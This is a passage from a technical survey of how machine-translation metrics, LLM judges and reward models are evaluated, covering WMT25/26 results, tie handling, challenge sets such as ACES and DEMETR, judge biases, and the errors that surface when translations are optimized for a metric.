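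WMT now compares only translations of the same source, a method it calls grouping by item. In the example, this leaves two pairs, and the evaluator gets neither right.

Ties are the other complication. Annotators often give two translations the same score, especially when both are perfect, but a neural metric produces long decimals and almost never gives exact ties. In *Ties Matter*, published in 2023, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag proposed an accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties:

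$$\mathrm{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C+T}{N}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in which people and the evaluator prefer the same output, $T$ is the number that both call a tie, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. Tie calibration lets metrics with decimal scores predict ties. It treats any two scores that differ by no more than a threshold $\varepsilon$ as equal, and a program picks the $\varepsilon$ that gives the metric its highest accuracy.

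Suppose people score three translations 100, 100 and 70, and a metric scores them 0.91, 0.90 and 0.80. Without calibration, the metric wrongly ranks the first translation above the second, so it gets two of the three pairs right. If score differences up to a threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ count as ties, it gets all three right. Accuracy calculated this way is slightly too high, because the program picks the threshold using the same human ratings that it then tests the metric on. A user with new outputs would have to fix the threshold in advance.

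Calibration can turn close scores into ties, but it can't break ties between identical scores, which LLM judges often produce because they tend to return round numbers. The measure also treats a false tie as no better than a wrong order. In training, however, a false tie gives the policy no reason to prefer either output, while a wrong order trains it to produce the worse one.

### Comparing samples from one policy

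Reinforcement learning needs an evaluator that gives the better of two outputs from the same system a higher score. The two standard measures, agreement with humans across systems and on single outputs, don't isolate this ability. For example, an evaluator that gives every output of system A 80 and every output of system B 70 ranks the two systems perfectly if A really is better, but it gives any two outputs from A the same score even when one is better.

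The same evaluator can do well at the segment level. Write the quality of system $k$'s $j$-th output for input $i$ as

$$q_{ikj} = a_i + b_k + c_{ikj}$$

where $a_i$ is how easy the input is, $b_k$ is the system's general quality, and $c_{ikj}$ is everything particular to that output. A system-level comparison on a shared test set depends on differences in $b$, since $a$ cancels and $c$ mostly averages out. A segment-level comparison depends on differences in $b$ and $c$ together. Two samples from one policy for one prompt share the same $a$ and $b$, so only $c$ separates them.

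If $b$ and $c$ vary equally and both are normally distributed, an evaluator that scores only each system's general quality will order 75% of segment pairs correctly. A team could easily mistake this for skill at judging translations, but the evaluator would be useless as a reward. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the policy produces several outputs for each prompt, and each output's reward is measured against the group's average. This evaluator would give all of those outputs the same score, say 80, so none would differ from the average and the policy would learn nothing.

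This example is extreme, since a real evaluator is given the text and not the name of the system. But text often shows which system wrote it, and an evaluator can learn that a certain style usually comes with good translations. Within one policy, nearly every output has that style, so it no longer helps the evaluator tell better outputs from worse ones.

WMT's data can't measure accuracy within a policy, because each system submits one translation per input. In 2025, the organizers also had people rate only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF, to avoid spending money on nearly identical translations. This is a sensible way to separate systems, but it tends to leave out comparisons between very similar translations, and two samples from one policy are often very similar.

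Selecting among samples gives some indirect evidence. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models produce a pool of candidate translations for each source by repeatedly refining them. They then had LLM judges compare every pair of candidates and selected the one with the most votes. On WMT25 data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately and selecting the one with the highest score.

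A likely reason is that a judge scoring candidates one at a time gives many of them the same or nearly the same score, while a direct comparison makes it distinguish between them. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, from 28 for 8 candidates to 120 for 16. The result also suggests that a judge's segment-level score depends partly on the prompt and format, so a team should validate the judge with the ones it will use in training.

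### Reward model benchmarks and judges as system rankers

RewardBench, the English benchmark on which M-RewardBench is based, measures segment-level accuracy grouped by input, without ties. Each item consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher, and its accuracy is the share of items it gets right. This method contradicts Gehrmann's argument that benchmarks for reward models resemble system-level assessment, because it does not average scores by system.

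His claim still partly holds, because the two answers often come from different models. In one part of RewardBench, the better answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse ones from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. A reward model could get most of these pairs right by recognizing the style of a strong model, much like the evaluator that gives every output of system A a score of 80. These items compare single answers but mostly test knowledge of $b$. The hard translation items in M-RewardBench, which pair translations with similar human ratings, are a better test of $c$, though the two translations may still come from different systems.

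*JuStRank* (Gera and colleagues at IBM, 2024) tests system ranking directly. In it, 48 judges, consisting of reward models and differently prompted LLMs, scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts. The researchers ranked the systems by each judge's average scores and compared each ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. The best judges had a Kendall correlation with the human ranking of just over 0.8. This is the share of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, so these judges agreed with the human ranking on just over 90% of pairs. Some reward models with about 8 billion parameters matched much larger LLM judges.

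Gera and colleagues also measured judges' decisiveness and bias. A decisive judge exaggerates gaps, so a system that people slightly prefer wins by a wide margin. A biased judge consistently overrates or underrates a particular system. Tests on single answers can easily miss this bias because they usually don't account for which system wrote each answer. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it.

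The same bias can affect ranking and training differently. Suppose a judge adds 5 points to any answer with bullet points, and system C always uses them. The judge will overrate C by 5 points in every ranking. If someone trains C against this judge, the 5 points at first cancel, because every sample gets them. But if C uses bullet points only half the time, those samples get 5 points more than the rest, and training will push C towards always using them. A judge can therefore rank systems well and still be unsafe as a reward, or rank them poorly and still choose well between one system's samples. Chatbot Arena's ranking also comes from votes on other prompts, so *JuStRank* gives no evidence about whether a judge was right on any single answer.

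### The WMT results for 2025 and 2026

The table shows selected averages from Lavie and colleagues over the 14 WMT25 language pairs with references. The metric TASER prompts OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, and YiSi-1 compares vector representations of the words in the translation and the reference.

| Evaluator | Uses a reference | System level (SPA) | Segment level (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
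| TASER, with reference | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER, without reference | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Claude 4 agrees with humans more than chrF does when ranking systems (0.833 vs. 0.789), but much less on single segments (0.352 vs. 0.554). A team that looked only at system-level scores would choose Claude 4, which might be a poor choice for selecting among drafts.

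Some of the gap at the segment level comes from access to a reference. With a reference, TASER gained 0.050 at the segment level but only 0.013 at the system level. The general LLM judges had no reference. chrF requires one, so its result has limited relevance to training, where references are usually missing.

Ties probably explain another part. One evaluator in the WMT25 results sees only the source, so it gives all translations of a segment the same score. Its accuracy of 0.193 should therefore be the average share of pairs that people rated equal. An evaluator that guessed at random and never gave ties would get half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored below that, but it ranks systems so well that it seems implausible that it has almost no skill at judging segments. A judge that tied 60% of pairs and ranked about three quarters of the others correctly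 would score about 0.36. If that is roughly what happened, Claude 4's signal on single segments is weak but not misleading.

By the same reasoning, if chrF never tied two translations, it correctly ordered about 69% of the pairs in which people preferred one translation to the other. That is clearly better than chance, but a policy trained on comparisons this accurate would get the wrong signal nearly a third of the time.

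Lavie and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the strong results of the older metrics. The organizers had chosen source texts for their difficulty, and the segments were whole paragraphs, so there were fewer of them per language pair than before. The translations also covered more languages and a wider range of quality. The switch to SPA is not the reason, since the older metrics do equally well on plain pairwise accuracy. Metrics such as COMET were also at a disadvantage because some teams had tuned their translation systems on them. None of these reasons would make chrF a good reward, because they concern the texts and systems in one year's test, and chrF still depends on the wording of the reference.

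For the two language pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai, GEMBA-v2, a set of prompts for GPT-4.1 mini, had the highest system-level score, 0.764. GPT-4.1 scored 0.725 at the system level and 0.496 at the segment level. Two language pairs are too few to say much about either model, but GPT-4.1's drop from 0.849 to 0.725 suggests that its ability to rank systems varies considerably by language.

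The 2026 edition changed the human standard to a contrastive version of ESA, in which the annotator sees three systems' translations of the same text side by side (WMT, 2026). This should make segment-level comparisons more reliable, because one person judges the competing outputs together and differences in strictness between annotators matter less. The three translations still come from different systems, so the change doesn't provide a within-policy test.

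References also changed. Professionals now correct machine translations instead of translating from scratch, or a program selects or generates the reference. A reference made by correcting one system's output will probably share much of that system's wording, which could give that system an undeserved advantage on chrF and similar metrics. The organizers planned to rerun the older metrics as baselines, along with newer language models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

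The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the evaluation findings from the October 2026 conference under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That would be a marked change from 2025, when small general models ranked systems much less well than GPT-4.1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.663 at the system level and Mistral 7B scored 0.527. Small models that anyone can download also cost much less to run on the very large number of outputs that reinforcement learning produces.

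### How large a score difference has to be

Developers usually have to interpret a single gap between two systems, such as an improvement of 0.01 on COMET-22. They can test it for statistical significance by repeatedly drawing random samples of the test segments and checking how often the higher-scoring system still leads. This shows whether that system would probably also score higher on more text of the same kind. It doesn't show whether people would prefer it, because a metric that consistently overrates one system's style will do so on every sample.

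Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a gap in metric scores must be before the difference between two systems is likely to be significant, both in human scores and by the metric's own significance test. For each pair of systems, they recorded the metric gap and whether the human scores differed significantly at the 5% level. They then fitted an isotonic regression, a curve that never falls, to estimate the probability of a significant human difference at any given metric gap. They did the same for the metric's own test. The table gives the gaps at which each probability reaches 80%.

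| Evaluator | Gap for significance on the metric's own test | Gap for a significant human difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| CometKiwi | 0.0046 | 0.048 | 10.4 |

A COMET-22 gap of 0.0041 is therefore usually significant by the metric's own test, but 80% confidence that people would also find a significant difference requires a gap about four times as large. For CometKiwi, the gap must be ten times as large, which is consistent with its poor system-level score. Adding test segments makes smaller gaps significant on the metric's own test without improving the metric, so the ratio between the gap people would confirm and the gap the test detects can grow with the test set.

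The 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma gained 0.013 on COMET-22, well above the smaller threshold and somewhat below the larger one. The comparison is rough because the thresholds apply to single language pairs, while the TranslateGemma result is an average over many and therefore less noisy. The thresholds also come from comparisons between largely unrelated systems. When a model has been trained on a metric or a close relative of it, some of the gain may come from exploiting the metric's errors, so the gap needed for the same confidence is larger by an unknown amount. Lavie and colleagues warn against using the thresholds to replace significance tests or human evaluation.

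Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead in a reward model's scores should mean that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring output. A team can check this by collecting pairs with a lead of about one point and counting how often people prefer the higher-scoring output. If they do so only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident. A 60% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.4 points, so the scores are about 2.5 times too spread out.

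SPA and segment-level accuracy can't detect this error, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged. The error still affects training when the policy's objective is its reward minus a penalty for KL divergence. Rewards that are 2.5 times too large have the same effect as a penalty 2.5 times too small, so the policy moves further from its starting point than the developers intended.

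## Challenge sets and tests for shortcuts

An evaluator's average agreement with people reveals little about whether it catches rare errors. Suppose one pair of translations in a hundred differs only in a number, and the evaluator can't tell which number is right. Guessing on those pairs lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point, which is easy to miss, but a policy trained on it would not be rewarded for getting numbers right.

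A challenge set tests whether an evaluator can detect known errors. Each item usually pairs an acceptable output with a version that contains one deliberate error, and the evaluator should give the acceptable output the higher score. Because the error is deliberate, the correct answer doesn't depend on whether raters would have spotted it. An evaluator that fails is probably relying on a shortcut, meaning a feature that often accompanies quality, such as fluency or similarity to the reference.

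### One wrong name at three levels of difficulty

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), a large challenge set for translation metrics, includes a Spanish sentence whose reference translation is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." Each incorrect translation replaces Madonna with Garza.

| Level | Correct translation | Incorrect translation |
|---|---|---|
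| 1 | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Madonna were influences on the album. | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Garza were influences on the album. |
| 2 | However, Michael Jackson, Prince, and Madonna were influences on the album. | Michael Jackson, Prince and Garza were, however, influences on the album. |
| 3 | The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though. | Michael Jackson, Prince and Garza were, however, influences on the album. |

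At level 1, the translations differ only in the name, so even a metric that counts matching words will usually score the correct one higher. At level 3, the incorrect translation contains 10 of the reference's 11 words and the correct one only 6. A metric that relies on word overlap will score the incorrect translation higher, although the error is the same as at level 1. Amrhein and colleagues built such items in 42 language pairs, changing numbers as well as names. From level 1 to level 3, the average result fell much more steeply for reference-based metrics than for QE metrics.

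They report results as a Kendall correlation $\tau$ in which ties count as errors. The share of pairs that the evaluator gets right is therefore $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.5 means 75%. The ACES results below are given as this share.

### What ACES and DEMETR found

ACES has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, covering 68 kinds of error. Amrhein and colleagues made many of them automatically from existing datasets. For omissions, they had a translation model translate a sentence with and without one of its phrases, then used the translation without the phrase as the faulty translation of the full sentence. They wrote other examples by hand, such as a literal translation of the German idiom "ich verstand nur Bahnhof" as "I only understood train station". The better of the two translations in an example often has faults too, so choosing between them is more realistic than choosing between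 a perfect text and a damaged copy.

In *ACES*, a follow-up to the 2022 paper, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) tested the metrics in WMT's 2023 competition. The table shows the percentage of pairs that five of these metrics got right. Overtranslation means using too specific a word, such as "BMW" for "car". GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to mark errors.

| Evaluator | Addition | Omission | Mistranslation | Untranslated text | Overtranslation | Wrong language |
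|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 87 | 71 | 39 | 68 | 8 | 83 |
| COMET-22 | 65 | 91 | 70 | 86 | 75 | 54 |
| CometKiwi | 77 | 96 | 81 | 45 | 88 | 35 |
| MetricX-23 | 49 | 78 | 79 | 74 | 90 | 26 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 52 | 64 | 58 | 55 | 73 | 43 |

No metric did best in every category. BLEU scored 8% on overtranslation because the incorrect translation is the reference with one noun changed, while the correct one is a paraphrase. GEMBA-MQM's results probably understate its quality, because when it finds no error in either translation the result is a tie, which counts as a failure.

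In the wrong-language items, the incorrect translation is a human translation into a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, and the correct one is machine output. A QE metric that receives no information about the target language can't detect that Catalan is wrong. But whatever the cause of the metric's failure, training a policy on it would do little to discourage output in the wrong language.

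Neural metrics also depend on the wording of the reference. In one group of items, an incorrect translation gave a dinosaur "crumbs" instead of claws. When the correct translation used "talons" instead of the reference's "claws", reference-based metrics ranked an average of 11 percentage points fewer pairs correctly in 2022, while QE metrics ranked 2 points more correctly. In 2023, reference-based metrics ranked 16 points fewer correctly.

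Some of these metrics ignore the source even when it shows which translation is correct. The English word "since" can mean "because" or "from the time that", but the French and German sources in ACES make clear which is meant. MetricX-23 always scored the translation with the time meaning higher, so it got all 106 time items right and all 106 cause items wrong. Its 50% average comes from a fixed preference rather than random guessing, and a policy could learn that preference during training.

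A new version of a metric can score higher overall but do worse on some types of error. Amrhein and colleagues combine the categories into an ACES-Score, which gives five times as much weight to serious errors as to minor ones and runs from −29.1 to 29.1. The ACES-Score of KG-BERTScore, a QE metric, rose from 17.3 in 2022 to 17.9 in 2023 after its developers changed one of its components. Over the same period, its accuracy fell from 90% to 77% on additions and from 65% to 35% on wrong-language items. Amrhein and colleagues kept easy items in the set to detect such losses.

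Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) controlled the errors more tightly in *DEMETR*. They took 100 sentences from each of ten languages, translated them into English with Google Translate, and corrected serious errors by hand. They then introduced one of 35 types of change at a time, producing about 31,000 examples. In one example, a Chinese consulate opens in 1997 instead of 1979. The two versions are otherwise identical, as at level 1 above, so the test is easier than much of ACES. BLEU got 78.7% of pairs right, COMET 94.8%, and Prism, the best of the 14 metrics, 98.9%. COMET-QE got 85.2% right, but was close to chance when one of the translations belonged to an entirely different sentence.

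Karpinska and colleagues also measured how much each error lowered the score. They compared the drop with the drop for an empty translation:

$$z = \frac{s(t)-s(t')}{s(t)-s(\text{empty})}$$

where $t$ is the original translation and $t'$ the damaged one. For BERTScore, which compares vector representations of the words in the translation and the reference, $z$ was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for a sentence without capital letters. The metric usually chose the right version in both cases, but deducted 7.5 times as much for the missing capitals.

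Simple accuracy on pairs can't reveal this problem. BERTScore would reward a policy much more for improving its capitalization than for improving the numbers in its output. A team choosing a reward should look at the size of each deduction as well as its direction.

### Very poor and catastrophic translations

Most competition systems are good, so metrics are rarely tested on very bad text. The Metric Score Landscape Challenge, which has run since 2023, includes output from weaker systems. According to Lavie and colleagues, its 2025 edition used low- to medium-quality Japanese–Chinese translations, along with empty strings and text in mixed or wrong languages. Some evaluators gave unexpected scores when the source or translation was empty. The set has only 369 items, but a policy can easily produce empty output, so a team should know how its evaluator scores it before training starts.

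Wrong-language output also occurred naturally in WMT25. Some systems wrote Serbian in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic, or produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. Lavie and colleagues call a translation catastrophic if the first annotator scored it below 10 out of 100. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for identifying catastrophic translations.

| Evaluator | English to Serbian | English to Bhojpuri |
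|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 86 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 39 |
| Claude 4 | 73 | 61 |
| CometKiwi | 55 | 58 |
| COMET-22 | 42 | 30 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 29 | 25 |
| TASER, without reference | 23 | 36 |
| Baseline that sees only the source | 8 | 18 |

TASER without a reference ranked whole systems as well as Claude 4 did, but it was far worse at finding catastrophic Serbian translations. A team that chose between the two on system-level agreement alone would have missed this weakness. The cause could simply be that the prompt doesn't specify the required script, which would be easy to fix.

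The automatic scores are also somewhat inflated, because Lavie and colleagues chose each evaluator's cutoff to maximize its F1 on these same translations. A team filtering new output would have to set the cutoff beforehand and would probably do worse.

### The WMT25 challenge sets

Four outside teams submitted challenge sets, including the landscape set, to WMT25. Another of these sets, CoDrift, contains 3,326 translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. CoDrift uses language models to vary the length of the irrelevant text and how close it stays to the topic. CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave these translations high scores.

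MetricX's developers trained the 2025 version on synthetic examples of fluent text unrelated to the source. If the version in this test had similar training, training on completely irrelevant translations was not enough to make it reliably penalize partly irrelevant ones. Partly irrelevant translations are arguably more dangerous in training, because a policy could reach them gradually by adding a little more irrelevant text each time.

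GAMBIT+ tests evaluators for gender bias. Each source text, in English, Turkish or Finnish, mentions an occupation without indicating the person's gender. Each of the 11 target languages requires a masculine or feminine form, so GAMBIT+ includes two translations that differ only in gender. An unbiased evaluator should score them almost equally.

All ten evaluators in the analysis showed statistically significant gaps between their scores for masculine and feminine forms. Most favoured masculine forms overall but often favoured feminine forms for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. With more than 8,500 source texts per language pair, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more. The average normalized gap was below 4% for one family of metrics, above 70% for rankedCOMET and above 100% for UvA-MT. These gaps are hard to compare because rankedCOMET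 converts COMET-22's scores to ranks, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one.

Even a small gap could have a large effect in training if it were always in the same direction. When nothing in the source favours either form, the masculine translation would receive a slightly higher reward every time, and the policy could end up using it almost exclusively.

The fourth set, SSA-MTE, measures ordinary agreement with human ratings, but in languages with little training data for evaluators. It has nearly 12,800 ratings for 11 language pairs involving sub-Saharan African languages. Most evaluators' rank correlations with the human ratings were below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa they fell to around 0.1. Lavie and colleagues report that chrF did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained metric among the submissions. Strong results in the usual WMT languages are therefore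 poor evidence that a metric can serve as a reward in these African languages.

### Sentinel metrics

A sentinel metric is an evaluator deliberately built without access to information it needs. One version receives only the source and another only the translation. If a sentinel does well, the test rewards something other than checking the translation against its source. Stefano Perrella and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024. They also recommended grouping by item, as WMT now does, which removes the source-only version's advantage.

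In WMT25, the sentinel that was given only the translation had a segment-level accuracy of 0.494, while GPT-4.1, which was also given the source, had 0.489. This sentinel was in the 17th of 38 groups at the segment level, ahead of every general LLM judge. Lavie and colleagues say that the sentinels ranked low throughout, as they should, which is true of the overall averages but not of this segment-level result.

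The result mainly shows a weakness in the test. A model can apparently predict many human preferences from the translation alone, perhaps because awkward or garbled text often has errors of meaning too. A segment-level accuracy of 0.49 is therefore not evidence that an evaluator has compared the translation with the source. For example, "I don't speak Spanish!" is good English, so a sentinel, which sees only the translation, could not detect that the Italian speaker said "we" and "Italian".

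GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 at the system level and the sentinel only 0.572, so GPT-4.1 was clearly using information that the sentinel lacked. Its low segment-level accuracy therefore doesn't show that it ignores the source, and frequent ties may have kept that accuracy down. CometKiwi is more worrying because it scored below the sentinel at both levels, with 0.484 for segments and 0.526 for systems.

Developers could easily run the same check on a reward model by hiding the user's question. If accuracy barely changes, the benchmark mostly measures whether an answer looks good in general. A polished answer to someone else's question could then score higher than a plain answer to the woman's question about insulin.

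### Style and wording in reward models

RM-Bench (Liu et al., 2024) separates the effect of an answer's content from the effect of its style. The same language model writes a correct answer and a subtly incorrect one, so the reward model can't pick the correct one by recognizing a stronger author. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per question. In the "easy" pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the "normal" pairs the styles match, and in the "hard" pairs the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

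Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest models at the time, got 89.0% of the easy pairs right, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones, where style and substance conflicted. Its average of 70.1% would not have shown that it did slightly worse than chance on the hard pairs.

Scores on RM-Bench have since risen sharply. In 2025, a model of the same size from the second Skywork-Reward series scored 92.8% overall. Its developers trained it on millions of carefully selected preference pairs, which may have made it much less sensitive to style. But RM-Bench was public by then, so the higher score can't show how much of the improvement extends to kinds of style the test leaves out.

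*reWordBench* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models make the same choices after RewardBench inputs are altered, for example by paraphrasing. The changes preserve the meaning or at least don't affect which answer is better. Leading reward models lost substantial accuracy even after small changes, and some fell well below 50%. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the high scores on the original benchmark reflect overfitting.

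Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the loss of accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions. It also helped with other kinds of change that the training had not covered.

### Length, position and self-preference in LLM judges

A longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information, so a fair test for length bias has to add length without adding content. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added reworded copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each chose the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

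A judge's preference for longer answers can have a large effect on rankings. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues found that one model's win rate was 22.9% when they told the model to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be wordy. They then used a regression to estimate the win rate if the answers were equally long, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Their correction applies to average win rates, so a team using the judge as a reward would need to deal with length separately.

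Position bias affects judges that compare two answers in one prompt. When Zheng's team presented each pair in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. In a larger 2025 study of 15 judges and more than 150,000 comparisons, Lin Shi and colleagues found that the bias varied considerably between judges and tasks and depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers. Close pairs are the most affected, and reinforcement learning produces many of them because the answers come from the same policy. Running both orders and treating conflicting verdicts as a tie removes the systematic advantage but doubles the number of judge calls. Reward models that score each answer separately avoid the problem.

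Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model's own answers may be better. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) fine-tuned models to become better or worse at recognizing their own text, and found that the better a model recognized its own text, the more it favoured it. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified from unjustified preferences. Stronger models' preference for their own answers was more often justified, but they still tended to favour their own answers when those were wrong. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

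That failure is especially relevant when the judge and the policy are versions of the same model, because the judge may approve the errors the policy is most likely to make. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

At WMT25, UvA-MT's evaluator scored each translation by the probability its language model assigned to it, and the same model was also entered in the translation contest. The evaluator's system-level score was 0.466, below the 0.509 of the sentinel, which does not take the translation as input. Self-preference may have contributed to the low score, but probability is also a crude measure of quality in general.

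Researchers have also found that some LLM judges can give high scores to answers with almost no content. A validation set should therefore include empty, near-empty and irrelevant answers, even if no competent model would currently produce them.

### Whether passing predicts wider robustness

Seven of WMT25's baseline metrics also appear in the 2023 ACES results, in the same or closely related versions. One of them, spBLEU, is BLEU calculated on fragments of words. The table compares the seven metrics' ACES-Scores with two later results. The F1 column shows the average F1 for detecting catastrophic translations in six language pairs.

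| Metric | ACES-Score | Catastrophic errors (F1) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 18.0 | 44.2 | 0.526 |
| COMET-22 | 13.5 | 37.5 | 0.709 |
| YiSi-1 | 11.5 | 40.2 | 0.791 |
| BERTScore | 9.7 | 41.2 | 0.770 |
| chrF | 3.7 | 33.3 | 0.789 |
| spBLEU | 0.0 | 33.3 | 0.784 |
| BLEU | −2.9 | 32.5 | 0.770 |

Metrics with a higher ACES-Score were generally better at detecting catastrophic errors, even though those errors came from new systems and often involved languages or scripts. They were not better at ranking systems. CometKiwi, for example, came first on ACES and last at the system level. Seven metrics are far too few for a firm conclusion, and some WMT25 systems had been tuned on COMET metrics, which hurt those metrics' rankings. Still, the pattern suggests that challenge sets and agreement scores measure different abilities, so neither can replace the other.

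Training evaluators to pass challenge sets has had mixed results. In *reWordBench*, training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of changes, and in alignment experiments, answers produced using the resulting reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those produced using a standard one. KG-BERTScore improved overall but got worse on three kinds of error. Developers can learn more from a challenge set if they train on some kinds of error and hold back others, because success on the held-back kinds is better evidence of a general improvement.

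Holding back test items doesn't help with faults that nobody has thought of. ACES covers 68 kinds of error and DEMETR covers 35, but an optimizer can exploit any feature that raises the score, including ones a linguist would never think to test. Teams can add each newly discovered fault to the challenge set, which helps prevent old problems from returning. To find new faults, they have to optimize a model against the evaluator and read the model's outputs.

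## What happens when translations are optimized for a metric

When a program searches for outputs that score highly, the outputs it selects reflect the evaluator's faults. For example, if the evaluator barely lowers a translation's score for a wrong date, wrong dates will appear too often. Thousands of training updates test the evaluator much more severely than choosing between a few drafts. Translation researchers have tried both, and in several cases they had people rate the results.

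### Choosing among many candidates

Translation models usually produce text by beam search, which looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model. That translation is often too literal. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the German sentence "Der Ausbruch sei 'mit Ansage' gekommen", which beam search turned into "The outbreak came 'with announcement'". A human translator wrote "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'". The human translation is much better English, but its log-probability under the model was −18.1, compared with −2.8 for the literal version.

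In quality estimation (QE) reranking, the translation model samples n candidates, a QE metric scores each one against the source, and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n sampling with a QE metric as the evaluator.

MBR decoding makes it possible to choose with a metric that needs a reference, even though no human reference exists. The program scores each candidate n times, using every candidate in the pool as the reference once, and keeps the one with the highest average:

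$$\hat h = \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y \in H} u(h,y)$$

Here $H$ is the pool of candidates and $u(h,y)$ is the metric's score for $h$ when $y$ is the reference. If the model is good, its samples resemble the translations that people might write, so a candidate that scores well against most of them should also score well against a human reference. For a pool of 1,000 candidates, the method requires a million metric scores, compared with 1,000 for QE reranking.

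Suppose a model produces three translations of "Non parliamo italiano", and a metric scores them against each other as follows.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: We don't speak Italian. | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| B: We do not speak any Italian. | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| C: I don't speak Spanish! | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

MBR decoding picks A. A QE metric that overrates lively English might give the three candidates 0.85, 0.80 and 0.90, and reranking would then pick C. MBR decoding is partly protected against this, because an odd candidate gets low scores when the others serve as references. The protection fails if most of the candidates share an error, or if the metric gives right and wrong candidates nearly the same score.

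### Wrong numbers among the winners

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this second kind of failure to study COMET. They trained small translation models between English and German, drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction, and ran MBR decoding with different metrics. They noticed wrong numbers and names in the translations chosen with COMET. In one, the year a musician called Green left his band changed from 1970 to 1980. In another, President Tebboune became "Tebboene". Translations with such errors were chosen even when most of the samples had the right number or name.

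A program then compared the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source, and the researchers checked every mismatch by hand, since "15:00" is a correct translation of "3 pm". For people's names, the program measured the overlap with a human reference as an F1 score.

| Metric used to choose | Numbers that were really wrong, both directions (%) | Match on names, English to German (F1, %) |
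|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 4.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2 | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6 | 53.3 |

Ordinary beam search matched 70.0% on names, and a second human translation matched 77.7%. The 2021 version of COMET, which learned from MQM ratings, made more than twice as many number errors as the 2020 version, which learned from direct assessment, even though MQM ratings are more reliable. The comparison doesn't show why.

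To measure the weakness directly, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one detail at a time in human translations and recorded how far the average COMET score against the same 100 samples fell. Changing a number lowered the score by an average of 0.037, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Substituting a single digit lowered it by only 0.024 in translations into English and 0.011 in translations into German. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a candidate with a wrong digit could easily outscore a correct one because of its wording.

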